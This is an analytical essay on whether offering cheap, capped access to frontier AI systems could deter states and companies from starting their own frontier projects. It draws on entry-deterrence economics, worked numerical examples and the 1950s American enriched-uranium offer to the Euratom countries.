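# Can offering capped AI access to everyone deter competing frontier projects?

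## What capped access for everyone would mean

Capped access means using an advanced AI system that someone else owns and runs, without the capabilities the owner withholds. A hospital, ministry or software firm sends requests over the internet to a model on the owner's computers and gets answers back. The user never receives the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, so it cannot remove the limits or keep using the system if the owner ends its access. The owner of an unrestricted system can use all of its capabilities without anyone's permission.

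Only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build AI as capable as the best in existence. An effort to do so is a frontier project, and many researchers and officials want there to be few of them. More projects could mean more developers skimping on safety to get ahead of one another, and more people with full control of a system that can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid. Capped access for everyone is one possible remedy. Whoever has the best systems (the supplier) would let every country and company use them cheaply, except for the most dangerous uses. The states and companies that could start their own frontier projects (the builders) would then have less reason to do so.

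Suppliers already cap their commercial models. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The general version, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests about cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) to an older model that is not capable enough to fulfil them. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for the other version, Claude Mythos 5, which it planned to offer only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A supplier can therefore cap access by filtering requests to its best model, with different filters for different customers. It could also cap access more bluntly, by offering last year's model or a model that does only medical work, or by limiting how many copies a customer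 can run at once.

Access is already wide. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world in January 2025. None of the three was available in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria. To discourage frontier projects, capped access would have to come with a lower price or a firmer promise of supply than the market already offers. If "everyone" is meant literally, it would also have to reach some of those six countries.

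### Access, the means to build, and money

A country that leads in AI could share things other than access. Dennis and colleagues distinguish access from the resources used to develop AI (chips, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods) and from the financial proceeds, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

Sharing the means to build AI fits poorly with the goal of having fewer frontier projects, because the same chips that run a hospital's diagnostic tool can also train a new model. A recipient with enough chips, data and know-how becomes better equipped to build one. Renting out computing power over the cloud is safer because the supplier can adjust or withdraw it, but the recipient can still use it to train models. Money is more neutral, since the recipient can spend it on anything, including a frontier project, but it compensates people who lose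 from AI without giving them any use of it. Access lets the recipient use the technology without gaining the ability to make it, at least if using it doesn't teach them much about building it.

Under capped access, the model has to run on machines that the supplier controls. If the supplier publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Capped access therefore excludes open-source models, although Dennis and colleagues count them as a way of sharing access, which is reasonable for their purposes.

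Many people who write about sharing AI's benefits want poorer countries to be able to build AI themselves. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may mean dependency, and Dennis and colleagues list conditions that stop recipients from developing competing models among the dangers of a badly designed offer. But when the purpose is to deter frontier projects, keeping recipients from developing such models is the goal. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine the two aims in one scheme based on redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how far that can work, because technology transfer spreads some of the skills that a frontier project needs.

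### Why access might keep builders from building

The claim is that capped access would deter frontier projects by reducing what builders gain from having their own system. Builders want a frontier system mostly to raise productivity, speed up research, and defend networks. Capped access would supply most of that soon and at a low price. Building their own would then add only the withheld uses, independence from the supplier, and any profit or prestige that comes with ownership. Since building would cost as much as before, some builders would not find these gains worth the expense, and fewer would build.

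*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and giving outsiders access to the rest. It argues that outsiders would then have less incentive to build their own AI industries. They would also grow richer as AI progressed, and so have more to lose by upsetting the arrangement. Dennis and colleagues argue that a state loses less by coming second in the race if it will receive a share of the benefits anyway. They add that some kinds of sharing could backfire, because a formal model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggests that help that narrows the gap can lead a trailing competitor to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

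Economists would call the supplier's move entry deterrence, meaning action by an established producer that makes it unprofitable for a newcomer to start. Military deterrence makes building worse through threats such as sanctions, sabotage or a cut-off of chips, whereas cheap access makes not building more attractive. The supplier must find a secret project before it can punish it, but an offer open to everyone could deter projects nobody has detected. However, a successful threat costs little because nobody has to carry it out, while the supplier has to pay for the offer every year, mostly for recipients who would never have built anything. The builder also has to believe that the supplier will keep providing access, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that plans around promised benefits ends up more exposed than before if the supplier reneges.

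Conditional access combines the two kinds of deterrence. A recipient that starts its own project loses its access, so the offer includes a threat. Most actual proposals are conditional in this way.

### The nuclear model

Several of the proposals borrow openly from nuclear history. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and farming, and suggested an international agency to hold and distribute nuclear material for those purposes. The speech and the reactor and fuel exports that followed became known as Atoms for Peace, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, first signed in 1968, made the idea a formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return,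 the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the parties to help one another with it, and the five states that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The treaty's weakness was that it did not forbid states without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically uses about 90 per cent. To raise the share, a modern plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, each of which passes slightly richer gas on to the next. Ignoring losses, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include 7 atoms of uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves reactor fuel at 4 per cent, and removing about 167 more leaves bomb material. Most of the enrichment is therefore done by the time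 the fuel is ready, and the same kind of machine can do the rest. A state with its own enrichment plant has the option of making bomb material, whatever it intended when it built the plant, while a state that buys its fuel abroad gets the electricity without that option.

Capped access tries to separate the benefit from the option in the same way, but its cap is weaker. Fuel enriched to 4 per cent cannot explode, whereas the filter on an AI model is software in front of a system that may well be able to do what the filter forbids. The approach also raises political doubts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics accused the nuclear regime of dividing states into tiers, and that AI schemes led by a "club" of advanced countries run the same risk. The review also reports Boudreaux's argument that the superpowers agreed on the treaty only once each was vulnerable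 to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that no such shared understanding exists yet for AI.

### Who has proposed it, and what they would offer

The best-known version of this idea is a paragraph in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and AI's benefits as the carrot, sharing those benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei calls this "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. Eventually, even the adversaries would find it better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The paragraph does not specify what form the benefits would take or what the coalition would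 withhold.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a different offer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, while trade and regulatory policy would spread AI's economic benefits within the group. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Because members would share the means to build AI, the arrangement would do little by itself to stop an ally from starting a frontier project. It would work against projects outside the coalition mainly by denying them chips and equipment.

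Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to proposing capped access as a distinct offer, though it is a rough note that its author does not plan to take further. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A US-led group of countries would build it together, on the model of the satellite consortium Intelsat. A country that stayed outside but agreed not to train frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive "cheap restricted API access", which lets its software send requests to the project's AI. It could also trade in AI products, would share 10 per cent of the project's equity with the other countries in good standing, and would have a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that trained a model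 with more than 10^27 computing operations without permission would lose all this and be shut out of AI-related trade. Only full members could buy frontier chips, so access to AI would be separate from the means to build it. The offer presumably includes money and security because access alone might not be enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, proposes a different bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and monitors those above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI. In a later defence of the plan, MIRI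 says that countries hesitant to join would be offered supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, safe applications and, for poorer members, technical help. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and lose their chip supplies. A project that came close to superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber-attacks, then the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

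The inducements in MIRI's plan resemble capped access, but the leading powers also stop frontier development. In Forethought's plan, the project goes on to build superintelligence while the countries in good standing hold off. A builder that accepts will fall further behind its supplier every year and will have less and less to bargain with if the supplier changes its mind. MIRI's plan avoids that problem but requires a much harder agreement between the United States and China.

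Other designs use chips as the reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The state could still build AI, subject to that regulation. Governments have also begun to discuss selective access. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes talks in June 2026 about giving "trusted partners" the most advanced American systems, partly to strengthen their cyber-defences against rivals such as China. Allies would then have a looser cap than the general public.

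### Four kinds of builder

These offers would reach very different recipients, so it helps to sort builders by their relation to the supplier. In nearly all the proposals, the supplier is American or US-led.

Rival companies want to sell AI as well as use it, and being a competitor's customer does not give them a product to sell. Forethought proposes that they could still do advanced research outside the forbidden areas and could buy a stake in the international project.

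Allied states already rely on the supplier for much of their security, but some still want their own AI and are funding sovereign AI programmes, which are state-backed efforts to own models or computing capacity. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) goes further and sets out how "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, could pool their resources to reach the frontier and perhaps overtake it. One of its main arguments is talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in bridge powers.

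Non-aligned states such as India can buy from either side. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India has unusual leverage because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. They suggest it might use that leverage to demand both frontier access and what it needs to develop frontier systems at home. A supplier of capped access would want to grant the access but not the means to develop such systems.

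Capped access for everyone would include rival great powers, which for an American supplier means above all China. In Amodei's 2024 essay, these rivals accept the bargain last, after the coalition has isolated them. Dennis and colleagues can imagine restricted, conditional sharing with a competitor if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, to reassure the competitor that its basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with anyone else.

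## Working out whether access changes a builder's choice

Whether capped access stops a project depends on what the builder would gain from a system of its own and what it would give up. Four quantities are enough for a rough answer. V is the value to the builder of owning an unrestricted system, and q is the probability that its project succeeds. F is the cost of the project, which the builder pays whether or not it succeeds. S is the net value of access, after subtracting its price and the risk of losing it. V, F and S are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars over ten years.

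To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the builder cares only about its average payoff, so a 50% chance of gaining 100 is as good as a certain gain of 50. Suppose also that a builder that succeeds has no further use for access.

### The three rules

Without an offer, a builder that stays out gets nothing. If it starts a project, it pays F and has a probability q of getting V, so its average gain is qV − F. It builds if

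qV > F.

With unconditional access, a builder that stays out gets S. A builder that starts a project ends up with V if it succeeds, and falls back on S if it fails, because the supplier still serves it. Its average gain is qV + (1 − q)S − F, and it builds if this is more than S. Subtracting S from both sides leaves

q(V − S) > F.

Conditional access ends when the project starts, so a builder that fails has nothing to fall back on. It gains qV − F on average, as it would without any offer, but it now gives up S to get it. It builds if

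qV − F > S.

Suppose that many builders share the same V, q and S but have different costs. Without an offer, every builder with a cost below qV builds. Unconditional access lowers that limit to qV − qS, so it deters builders whose costs fall in a range qS wide. Conditional access lowers the limit to qV − S, so the range is S wide (if S is larger than qV, the offer deters everyone and the range is qV wide). The two ranges differ by (1 − q)S because unconditional access insures the builder against failure, which makes it more willing to try.

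Conditional access must be worth at least qV − F to stop a builder, where q is the project's chance of success. Unconditional access must be worth 1/q times as much, so the condition matters most for projects that are unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, unconditional access must be worth ten times as much as conditional access. If it is 90 per cent, unconditional access must be worth only about 1.1 times as much.

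### A worked example

A hypothetical builder with V = 100, q = 0.5, F = 40 and S = 30 would build without an offer, because half of 100 is 50, which exceeds the project's cost of 40. With unconditional access it wouldn't build, because success would add only 70, and half of that is 35, which is less than 40. Conditional access would also deter it, because building would bring 10 on average and staying out would bring 30.

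The unconditional offer only narrowly deters the builder. Suppose there is a 30 per cent risk that the supplier cuts the builder off, which would leave the builder 20 worse off than if it had never relied on access. S is then 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20, or 15, and the builder builds. It also builds if it learns enough from using the supplier's system to reduce the cost of its own project to 32, or if military uses that the supplier withholds raise V to 130.

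| Invented case (q = 0.5 throughout) | V | F | S | Unconditional access: q(V − S) against F | Conditional access: qV − F against S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 30 | 35 < 40, stays out | 10 < 30, stays out |
| Risk of a cut-off | 100 | 40 | 15 | 42.5 > 40, builds | 10 < 15, stays out |
| Access lowers the cost of building | 100 | 32 | 30 | 35 > 32, builds | 18 < 30, stays out |
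| Military value | 130 | 40 | 30 | 50 > 40, builds | 25 < 30, stays out |
| Cut-off risk and lower cost | 100 | 32 | 15 | 42.5 > 32, builds | 18 > 15, builds |
| Cut-off risk and military value | 130 | 40 | 15 | 57.5 > 40, builds | 25 > 15, builds |
| Lower cost and military value | 130 | 32 | 30 | 50 > 32, builds | 33 > 30, builds |

Conditional access still deters the builder under any one of the three changes, but not under any two together. When access lowers the cost of building, the deterrent is somewhat weaker than the table suggests, because the builder has to take access and learn from it before it can start a project at the lower cost. If it has already enjoyed more than 12 of the 30 by then, building is the better choice. As long as a project stays secret, the rule for unconditional access applies.

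### Estimating the quantities

S should include only what the offer adds to what the builder could get anyway. Suppose the builder in the example can already buy access with a net value of 15 on the open market. Without the offer, it builds, because 0.5 × 85 = 42.5, which is more than the cost of 40. An offer that raises the value of access to 30 stops it, but such an offer changes the decision only when building costs between 35 and 42.5. That range is half as wide as it would be if the builder had no other access. A condition on the offer is weaker for the same reason, because a builder that loses the offer but can return to the open market loses only the difference.

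The risk of a cut-off also belongs in S. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments treat access to frontier models as a strategic dependency, list the risk of losing it in national risk registers, and regularly test whether security-critical work can switch to open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on computers in their own country. Having a fallback reduces the damage from a cut-off, which makes relying on access more attractive. If it reduced the loss in the example from 20 to zero, S would rise from 15 to 21, and the builder would again stay out, though only just (39.5 against 40). A supplier that wants to discourage frontier projects might therefore benefit from helping its customers prepare for a cut-off, as long as the preparations don't make a frontier project much cheaper.

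Published estimates of F are often too low. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments choosing how to obtain large language models, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list a training cost of about $5.6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They caution that such figures often cover only the final training run, not the rest of development. They also stress that few people have the necessary skills, and say that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years, which affects q as well as F.

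V falls quickly unless the builder keeps spending. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast other products take market share from a frontier model in its first year. At the measured rate, a model would keep only about 8 per cent of its original share after twelve months, and newer rivals account for four-fifths of the loss. A country that reaches the frontier once and then stops spending would soon own a dated system. F should therefore include the cost of keeping up, which a customer with access leaves to the supplier.

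The assumption that success makes access redundant is doubtful. Lu and colleagues observe that governments typically buy commercial models for routine tasks and keep more control over critical or sensitive ones. If a successful builder keeps access and still gets a fraction r of its value, the rule for unconditional access becomes q(V − (1 − r)S) > F. When r is one half, the builder in the example builds, because 0.5 × 85 is more than 40. When r is 1, unconditional access has no effect on the decision.

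### The replacement effect

The rule for unconditional access resembles the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist may have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. A monopolist that earns 30 from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one gains only 70 by inventing it, because the new profit replaces the old, while a newcomer that earns nothing gains the full 100. Economists call this the replacement effect. Access puts a builder in the monopolist's position by giving it something that its own system would replace.

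The effect applies only to uses that access supplies. Let M be the part of V that access could not provide, however cheap and reliable, such as withheld military uses or independence from the supplier. The gain from success is always at least M, so if qM is more than F, the builder builds however good the unconditional offer is. In the example, that happens when M is more than 80. Adding money to the offer would not help if the builder kept the money after succeeding, so to deter a project, the payments would have to stop when it starts.

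Arrow's comparison also leaves out what happens if someone else builds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

Builders deciding whether to accept access could be in a similar position. Suppose that access is worth 30 to the builder in the example if its neighbour stays out, but only 18 if the neighbour starts a project. The builder then stays out if its neighbour does, but builds if its neighbour builds, because 0.5 × 82 is 41. Two such neighbours might both accept the offer or both reject it, depending on what each expects of the other. This is a reason to make the offer publicly and to everyone at once,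 since each builder then relies less on guesses about what its neighbours have agreed to.

### Whether a low price will last

S depends on the price of access over many years, and the supplier can change that price. Joe Bain, another American economist, argued in the mid-twentieth century that an established firm might use limit pricing, charging less than it could to make its market unattractive to newcomers. But a newcomer cares about the price it will face after it enters, and it may learn little about that from today's price.

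Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, showed that if a newcomer already knows everything that matters about the established firm, a low price before entry doesn't affect its decision, so the established firm has no reason to charge one. If the firm's costs are private, a low price can matter because it may signal that costs are low and that the firm would be hard to compete with. But if only a low-cost firm can afford to send that signal, the newcomer learns the firm's costs and enters as often as it would if they were public. When the signal is less clear, Milgrom and Roberts found that entry could be less or more likely than with full information.

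A company that wants to sell AI fits this model fairly well, since the supplier's price affects what it could charge. A state that wants AI for its own use is both a customer and a potential producer, and its main worry is that the price will rise once it has given up its project. By then its engineers will have found other jobs, and the supplier will have less to fear from raising the price. In the example, S has to stay above 20 for unconditional access to work, so the builder should reject the offer from the start if it expects the price to rise by more than 10. The builder might take a low price as a reassuring sign that access is cheap to provide and will probably stay cheap. It might also infer that frontier systems are becoming cheaper to build, which would lower its estimate of F.

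*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies limit pricing to AI. In its model, an established developer licenses its model to a company that adapts it for users, and a rival later offers a competing model. The company's experience with the original model makes it reluctant to switch, while the developer's published tools and documentation make switching easier. In one extension, the rival must pay a fixed cost to enter, and the developer posts its fee before the rival decides. If experience outweighs the help from published tools, a low fee keeps the company from switching, and the rival stays out. The fee has to be binding, because otherwise the developer would raise it once the rival had stayed out. Xu and colleagues suggest that a public tariff or a licensing agreement could bind the developer, at least for a billing or contract period. A state giving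 up a frontier project would need the commitment to last much longer.

In the same model, the developer can sometimes deter entry without charging a low fee. It can publish less, which makes the rival's model more expensive for the customer to adapt, so the rival earns too little to recover its entry cost. In the numerical illustration, this is the most profitable strategy when the entry cost is between about 2.8 and 7.0 units, and the developer charges the monopoly fee once the rival has stayed out. At higher entry costs, no rival would enter anyway, so the developer can publish everything and still charge that fee. Building at the AI frontier is very expensive, so a supplier interested only in profit may not need low prices to keep newcomers away. Governments that want cheap access as a safety measure might have to pay for it or require it.

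### Capacity as a commitment

A supplier can also make its future behaviour more predictable by investing in something that is hard to undo. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, analysed how an established firm's decisions before entry shape what a newcomer expects to happen afterwards. In his model, the established firm builds capacity, the newcomer decides whether to enter, and then the firms compete. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes, explains how Dixit corrected an earlier model by Michael Spence in which firms held idle capacity as a warning. That warning was not credible because the firm would not have wanted to use the capacity once the newcomer had arrived, and capacity deters entry only if using it would still be profitable after entry.

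Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, gives a simple numerical version. The price is 3 minus total output, a unit of capacity costs 1, and producing a unit costs another 1. Suppose a newcomer must make at least 0.2 units. An established firm with a capacity of 0.8 can keep it out, because entry at that size would bring total output to 1 and the price to 2, so the newcomer would only break even. The established firm earns 0.16 this way, compared with 0.125 if it lets the newcomer in.

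Now suppose demand is equally likely to be high, which adds two-thirds to the price at any given output, or low, which subtracts two-thirds. When demand is low, the established firm cuts its output to about 0.57, because selling more would push the price down too far. The newcomer gets a price of about 1.57 when demand is low and 2.67 when it is high. The average, about 2.12, is more than its cost of 2, so it enters. To keep it out, the established firm has to build more capacity, which makes deterrence less profitable. Maskin concludes that uncertainty makes firms less likely to choose deterrence.

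Some of this applies to AI. Data centres are expensive to build, and a supplier that has already paid for them has good reason to keep them in use. But demand for AI and the cost of producing it are very hard to predict. By Maskin's argument, this makes deterrence more expensive. The chips can also train new models, so owning them doesn't commit the supplier to serving customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI labs, assumes that competing labs devote half their computing power to research.

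A state that builds for its own use has no sales to lose in a price war, so the mechanism in Dixit's model doesn't apply to it. Spare capacity still matters to such a state because it makes the supplier less likely to ration access when demand surges. Capacity reserved by contract for foreign customers would raise S more than capacity the supplier can redirect at will.

### Licensing a rival so that it doesn't invent

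Conditional access is close to a strategy that the economist Nancy Gallini described in *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984). She argued that an established firm may license its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to develop its own, possibly better, technology. The licence gives the competitor part of the market. If that share is worth more than the competitor's own research would earn on average, the competitor accepts, and the established firm no longer has to worry about being overtaken.

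In the example, the builder expects to gain 10 from its project, so a licence worth more than 10 would stop it if starting the project meant losing the licence. Suppose the supplier would lose 60 if the project succeeded. With an even chance of success, the supplier expects to lose 30, so it should be willing to give up as much as 30 to prevent the project. Both are better off if the licence is worth more than 10 to the builder and the supplier gives up less than 30 to provide it.

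The bargain is less attractive if the supplier has to offer it to everyone, whereas the firm in Gallini's model chooses whom to license. If a supplier makes the same offer to ten recipients and only one of them would have built, it still avoids an expected loss of only 30, so the offer is worthwhile only if it loses no more than 3 on each recipient. The supplier of an AI system might still be able to make an attractive offer within that limit, because a system can be worth far more to its users than it costs to run.

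Licensing can also encourage research. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that licensing can eliminate wasteful research spending, but that it increases research in a two-firm market when the firms start with similar technologies. One reason is that a firm just behind the leader can hope to invent something better and license it to the leader. This suggests that AI access is least likely to deter companies already close to the frontier.

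Gallini's licensee receives the technology itself, so it probably learns more about building a rival system than a customer with capped access would. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) examines how licensing can have a "boomerang" effect on later competition to innovate. It also studies grant-back clauses, which require a licensee to share its improvements with the licensor. A common antitrust complaint is that these clauses reduce the licensee's incentive to do research, but that effect would be an advantage for a supplier of capped access.

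### Builders that want more than profit

Limit pricing, excess capacity and licensing all work by affecting a builder's profits. Rival companies are the builders most likely to respond, but selling to customers may not be their main reason for building. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models labs competing for a prize that doesn't include revenue from customers. These labs develop faster than they would under a common rule, mostly because of the contest for the prize and partly because each lab bears only some of the danger its research creates. The exact split depends on which cause is removed first, and the strength of the contest is set to match labs that put half their computing power into research, so the result is only suggestive about real companies' motives. But if a company expects a prize of this kind, cheap access for its potential customers will reduce V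 very little.

Governments often build AI models for reasons other than profit. Lu and colleagues mention control over how a model presents history and national identity, the power to set a country's own rules for political content, protection against a vendor that changes its prices or suspends service, and the ability to keep public services running in a crisis.

A supplier can address some of these concerns. Fear of a price rise or a suspension lowers S, and a credible long-term contract could raise it again. The supplier could also let each country adjust how the model handles politics and history, which would give the country some of the control it would otherwise have to build its own model to get. Crisis resilience is harder to provide. Placing the supplier's machines inside the country would keep the system running if international connections failed, but it would also make the model's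 weights and limits harder to protect.

Access to a supplier's AI cannot make a state independent of that supplier. Suppose that a state values independence at 90 and the uses that access can supply at 30, so that V is 120, with q and F as before. The state would build even if it had perfect unconditional access, because the project would still bring an average of 45 in independence, more than its cost of 40. The threat of losing access worth 30 would stop it, since building would bring only 20 on average after subtracting the project's cost. But a state that cares this much about independence may also resent a promise not to build, and if that resentment reduces the value of the deal by more than 10, it builds anyway.

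## Setting the price: cheap uranium in the 1950s and shared telephone networks

In the mid-1950s the United States offered Western Europe enriched uranium for reactors at less than half the price the Europeans expected to pay to make it themselves. It withheld weapons-grade uranium and the technology for producing it. These terms were close to those of capped access. After the offer, five governments declined to build an enrichment plant with France.

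### The plant France wanted

From 1955 to 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany negotiated the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. In July 1955 the French delegation raised the possibility of a joint enrichment plant. Deschamps, in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*, puts its estimated cost at about 50 billion French francs (roughly $140 million at the time) and says it would have taken five to seven years to bring into operation.

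The plant would have used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so each barrier enriches the gas a little. The pumping takes enormous amounts of electricity. In 1956, the American diffusion plants used about 12 per cent of all the electricity produced in the United States (Skogmar 1999, *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*).

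France wanted a fuel supply that did not depend on the Americans, who for years had refused to share their knowledge or to exchange uranium-235 for French plutonium. It also wanted to keep open the option of nuclear weapons. Its nuclear budget was four times that of its five partners combined, but it still needed help with the cost. It had first turned to Britain, which was interested because it hoped to sell France reactors in return. Britain had to refuse in early 1955 after the United States objected, citing its agreements with Britain on nuclear secrets.

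The partners were receptive at first. In November 1955 experts from all six countries agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium. In April 1956 the Spaak Report, the basis for the treaty negotiations, called for an enrichment plant as soon as possible but did not commit anyone to paying for it.

### The American offer

In December 1955, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Office of European Regional Affairs* proposed giving the six countries blueprints, technical assistance and loans for an enrichment plant if they ran it through a common authority and accepted inspections. Gerard Smith, the department's adviser on atomic energy, objected that fuel from the American plants would be much cheaper, that Europe was short of electricity, and that the United States would be "making the Europeans independent of us". At a meeting in January 1956, officials of the U.S.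 Atomic Energy Commission added that France seemed to want weapons. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that the United States might instead sell the Europeans uranium for less than it would cost them to produce it.

On 22 February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20 tonnes of uranium-235 for reactors abroad. The offer covered all foreign programmes, as a report that the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) sent to the State Department in April shows, although Deschamps describes it as an offer to the six. The commission thought that the six could have between 5 and 10 tonnes, followed by yearly deliveries to keep their reactors running. The uranium would normally be enriched to no more than 20 per cent. Buyers had to let American inspectors check that they were not diverting it to military use, could not pass it on to other countries, and had to send the spent fuel to plants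 that the commission ran or approved. None of these conditions cut off a country that built its own enrichment plant, so in that sense access was unconditional.

In November, the United States set a price of about $16 per gram of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, down from the $25 it had announced in August 1955. Less enriched uranium cost proportionately less. Foreign buyers would pay the same as American ones, and the commission said it intended to keep prices stable. The United States also promised to include long-term fuel commitments in its agreements, covering roughly the economic life of each reactor, and to pay $12 a gram to buy back the plutonium the reactors produced.

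According to Deschamps, the American price was less than half the estimate for the European plant. In *A Target for Euratom*, a report the six governments had commissioned, Armand, Etzel and Giordani (1957) thought European uranium would probably cost two to three times as much as American uranium. They attributed the difference to the size of the American plants, cheap power, cheap finance and more advanced technology. The weapons programme had also paid for those plants, which by then could produce far more than the military needed. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were dumping the surplus and would raise prices later.

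If European uranium would have cost two to three times the new American price, uranium enriched to 20 per cent at the joint plant would have cost $32 to $48 per gram of uranium-235. The old American price of $25 was already lower, so the cut widened an existing gap. The larger change in 1956 was probably that the United States offered enough uranium for a power programme and promised to keep supplying it.

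It is less clear that Washington made the offer in order to stop the plant. Deschamps writes that Eisenhower was determined to dissuade the six, especially France. In its April report, however, the commission expected guaranteed supplies to let the Europeans put off building, but recommended that the United States do nothing to stop them from building, because part-ownership of a plant might be their strongest incentive to integrate. American officials also hoped to bind West Germany to the West, get inspectors into European reactors and create a market for American ones.

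They also kept enrichment technology secret throughout, which made the European plant more expensive than it would have been with American or British help. Because the low fuel price was combined with a high cost of building a plant, we can't tell from this episode what the low price would have achieved alone.

### Why the five partners declined

The offer had an effect within weeks. On 26 March 1956 Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who led the negotiations, conceded that it made a European plant less important. By the end of the year officials at the French foreign ministry thought that the price of uranium-235 made the partners increasingly likely to refuse. Their view is good evidence because the French had strong reasons to hope the partners would agree. In December France nevertheless proposed to start building on 1 July 1957. At the study group's final meeting in May 1957,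 only France favoured building immediately.

The five doubted that the plant could ever make a profit and hoped American prices would fall further. The technical difficulty, electricity use and long construction time also put them off. They feared political trouble over a European factory whose output could go into bombs, which Washington openly opposed.

West Germany had its own reasons for not backing the plant. German industrialists saw Euratom as a French attempt to impose state control on them and expected more from working with American and British firms. At a summit in early November 1956, Chancellor Adenauer declined to commit Euratom to paying for the plant. The Americans had not yet published their new prices, so the price cut cannot have influenced him, though the February offer may have.

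Armand and colleagues took the argument for independence seriously. Their report, written a few months after the Suez crisis had interrupted oil supplies, opens with a long warning about Europe's reliance on oil from the Middle East. They accepted that dependence on American uranium would be a good reason to build an enrichment plant if Europe had to import large quantities permanently, but they didn't think it would. They expected reactors to run increasingly on plutonium from other reactors, and perhaps eventually on natural uranium alone, so a plant that took years to build might be little used once it was ready. They concluded that Europe could start its power programme and decide about enrichment later.

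That forecast was too optimistic. Skogmar notes that using plutonium as reactor fuel later ran into technical, economic and environmental problems. The offer therefore worked partly because customers underestimated how long they would depend on it. An AI supplier could not count on the same mistake, since few governments expect to need less AI in ten years.

Two of the five, West Germany and Italy, joined France in pursuing enrichment even though cheap American fuel was already on offer. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this second attempt. In 1957 the three countries' defence ministers negotiated an agreement under which the Germans and Italians would give money and technical support for a joint enrichment plant. The agreement was part of wider cooperation that included making parts of nuclear weapons.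 De Gaulle cancelled it after coming to power in 1958 because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to having the bomb.

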